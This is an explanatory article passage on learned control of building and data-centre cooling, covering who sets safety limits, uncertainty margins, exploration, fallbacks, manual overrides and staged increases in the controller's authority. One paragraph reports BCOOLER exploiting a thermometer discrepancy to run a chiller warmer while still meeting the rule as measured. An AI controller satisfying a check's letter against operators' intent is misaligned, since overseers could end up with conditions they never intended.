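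In one such case, the researchers wrote rules by hand instead of training the networks to predict far ahead. To protect the chillers, the software may not switch them on and off more than once every two hours, so it has to predict whether the plant can run without a chiller for that long. The rules set the number of running chillers, and BCOOLER chose the other settings.

Google's data centre system follows a similar cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, however, call the Google system's core algorithm similar to BCOOLER's. Whether it counts as reinforcement learning makes little difference to safety, because both systems depend on forecasts and on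 limits that people wrote.

### Who set the limits

| Safety measure | Google's data centres | The two buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the controller may choose | Data centre operators | Facility managers, Trane and the researchers |
| Second check on site | Local control system, within boundaries the operators control | Building management system |
| Caution about uncertain predictions | Google and DeepMind | The researchers |
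| Automatic exit after a violation | Google and DeepMind | The researchers and Trane |
| Fallback controller | The site's existing rules | Trane's rule-based controller |
| Manual override | Operators, at any time | Trane or the researchers, at any time |

Gamble and Gao list three further measures in the data centres: continuous monitoring for violations, constant communication between the cloud software and the site, and a smooth handover that prevents sudden changes to the equipment. In the buildings, BCOOLER could start only after an operator flipped a switch. If anyone turned it off manually, Trane had to flip the switch again.

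### Uncertain predictions and exploration

The ten networks have the same structure but start from different random values and see the data in a different order, so they disagree most where data is scarce. BCOOLER treats the standard deviation of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit, a combination passes only if

average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

Suppose the water supply must stay at or below 45°F, and the networks predict an average peak of 44.2°F. Adding a standard deviation of 0.5°F gives 44.7°F, so the combination passes. If the standard deviation were 1°F, the total would be 45.2°F and the software would discard the combination. This margin is modest, since a combination exactly at the cut-off would break the limit about one time in six if prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

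Uncertainty also affects the final choice. Suppose two combinations pass, one with a predicted power use of 500 ± 10 kW and the other with 505 ± 40 kW. Normally, BCOOLER adds the uncertainty to the prediction and picks the lower total, so it chooses the first, at 510 kW against 545 kW. In 5% of steps it explores, subtracting the uncertainty instead and choosing at random, with lower results more likely to be picked. The second combination is then the more likely choice, at 465 kW against 490 kW, and it might save a lot of energy.

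That comes to about 14 exploratory choices a day. BCOOLER explores only among combinations that passed both filters, unlike the grid-world agent that also tried blocked actions.

BCOOLER needed to explore because it could learn little from the ordinary controller's records. That controller follows fixed rules and had kept many settings the same, so the networks learned to predict power use without using the settings. The researchers wrote a few dozen tests of relationships that experts knew to be true, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They then chose the networks' inputs by hand until the predictions agreed better with the tests. They also trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although the ordinary controller had produced about ten times as much.

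Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), found the same problem on one of Google's server floors. For three hours, their software randomly varied fan speeds and water valves within a range that past records showed to be safe, with a cap on the size of each change. The resulting controller ran at about 7% lower cost than one trained on a week of ordinary records. Where no records show what is safe, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

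### Constraints that came to light in operation

Facility managers could easily tell when a situation was unacceptable, but they had never needed to list every constraint in advance. Discussions with them and Trane produced 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager.

The list turned out to be too strict in places, which the researchers noticed in three ways:

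- In some cycles, no combination of settings survived the filters. The researchers traced this to constraints that contradicted each other.
- The ordinary controller sometimes used settings that were forbidden to BCOOLER and that BCOOLER would otherwise have chosen.
- The ordinary controller itself broke some of the limits.

Trane and the researchers then corrected or relaxed the constraints. These signs all indicate rules that are too tight. A missing rule would not produce an empty list, because it leaves more combinations available. Someone would have to notice the bad result.

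Even a correct limit depends on the sensor used to check it. Once, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main pipe to exactly 45°F and saved energy without breaking the rule. If the thermometer on the main pipe had been the faulty one, the water would have been warmer than the operators intended.

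### What the savings were measured against

Two later deployments trained their controllers without trial and error on the live plant. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that learned in a physics simulator and has set the airflow in one pilot region since 2021. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in China. Because these records varied little, the team built the room's layout and a basic symmetry of physics into the model to learn more from them.

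| Deployment | Reported saving | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later, per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| Google server floor | About 9% of cooling cost | Separate days under similar conditions |
| BCOOLER | 9% and 13% of the plant's energy | Alternating days over three months |
| Meta | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | Ordinary airflow settings; no account of how the average was calculated |
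| Server rooms in China | 14–21% of air-cooling energy, relative to server energy | Selected periods with similar server loads |

The percentages cannot be ranked because each refers to a different part of the cooling system. BCOOLER's comparison is the most careful. The learned and ordinary controllers alternated daily, and the researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. Engineers had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

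BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low demand. It had less room to optimise when the plant was close to full capacity. Both tests ran between the cool and hot seasons, so the savings over a whole year could differ. BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. The researchers could not test its components separately in three months, so they do not know which ones mattered.

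Google's comparison with its own past is weaker evidence because other changes at the data centres could have contributed to the 30%. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from deployments still lags behind the development of algorithms.

### Giving the controller more authority

When Google moved from recommendations to direct control, it deliberately kept the new system within a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduces the savings but do not say by how much, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They attribute the rise in savings from 12% to 30% to additional data, so the rise is not evidence of how much looser limits would save. Luo and colleagues also give no figure for the effect of relaxing BCOOLER's constraints.

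The server-floor experiment gives a rough indication of the possible savings. The controller cut costs by 6% when it had to regulate the air leaving the cooling units, as the old controllers did, and by 9% when it could directly regulate the temperature beside the servers. Part of the gain came from letting conditions run slightly closer to their limits.

The server rooms in China provide the clearest record of growing trust. At first, the operator let Zhan and colleagues control only four of the cooling units in each room. After those tests went well, they controlled six and finally all of them:

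| Units under learned control | Saving in room A | Saving in room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All (11 in room A, 10 in room B) | 21% | 20% |

The stages were months apart, and all the figures use the same two days in May as a baseline, so the season may explain some of the increase. In separate short tests, the savings also tended to grow with the number of units. Over more than 2,000 hours, the policy never broke a temperature limit.

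This policy has no filter that removes unsafe actions. The temperature limits are penalties in its reward, chosen with advice from on-site engineers. Each sensor adds a penalty proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − limit)), where T is the temperature in °C. This term is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above, so the reward favours staying well below the limit. On a small test system with 22 servers, increasing the penalty five- or tenfold changed the cooling energy by less than 5%, with no consistent direction, though each test lasted only six hours. Zhan and colleagues concede that penalties may not be enough under unusual conditions.

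Chemical plants have followed similar steps. At two sites of the German company Evonik, operators still review the recommendations of a predictive model, which does not use reinforcement learning. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that steam use fell 6% in one process and that Evonik plans to send the model's results to the control system automatically.

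Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that the Japanese company Yokogawa first tested its reinforcement learning controller in a 35-day trial on two valves of a distillation column in 2022. The plant adopted it permanently in 2023, and in November 2026 Yokogawa made the technique a standard function of its plant control system. At a Saudi gas plant, engineers tested Yokogawa's agents in a simulator and then introduced them one section at a time. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that removes acid gases. The plant kept its existing automatic safety cut-offs.

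### Why a chiller plant is easier to protect than a walking robot

BCOOLER makes one decision every five minutes, while the A1 robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes made 6,000 in the same time. If BCOOLER chooses badly, the water usually changes temperature slowly enough for the next decision, or a person, to correct the mistake. A robot that missteps can fall within a second. Operators also tolerate small, brief violations of the limits on sensor readings, but a robot's fall is all or nothing.

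The plant also already has a fallback, so nobody has to train one. BCOOLER's fallback was the building's usual controller, which ran the building every other day during the test. A walking robot's recovery policy, by contrast, can cause extra falls if it is not good enough.

However, slow dynamics make learning harder. BCOOLER collects about 300 data points a day, as many as the A1 collected in 15 seconds. Yet the facility manager expected BCOOLER to match the ordinary controller within a few weeks, and the researchers had no accurate simulator to generate more data.

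Newer data centres are also losing this advantage. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned cooling control, notes that thousands of AI chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers for liquid cooling respond only after the coolant warms up, three to five minutes late, so operators overcool the chips, which wastes energy. Phaidra's agent monitors the power supply to the racks instead and responds in under ten seconds. In tests against well-tuned conventional controllers, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80%. If the cooling still falls behind, the chips slow down to prevent damage.
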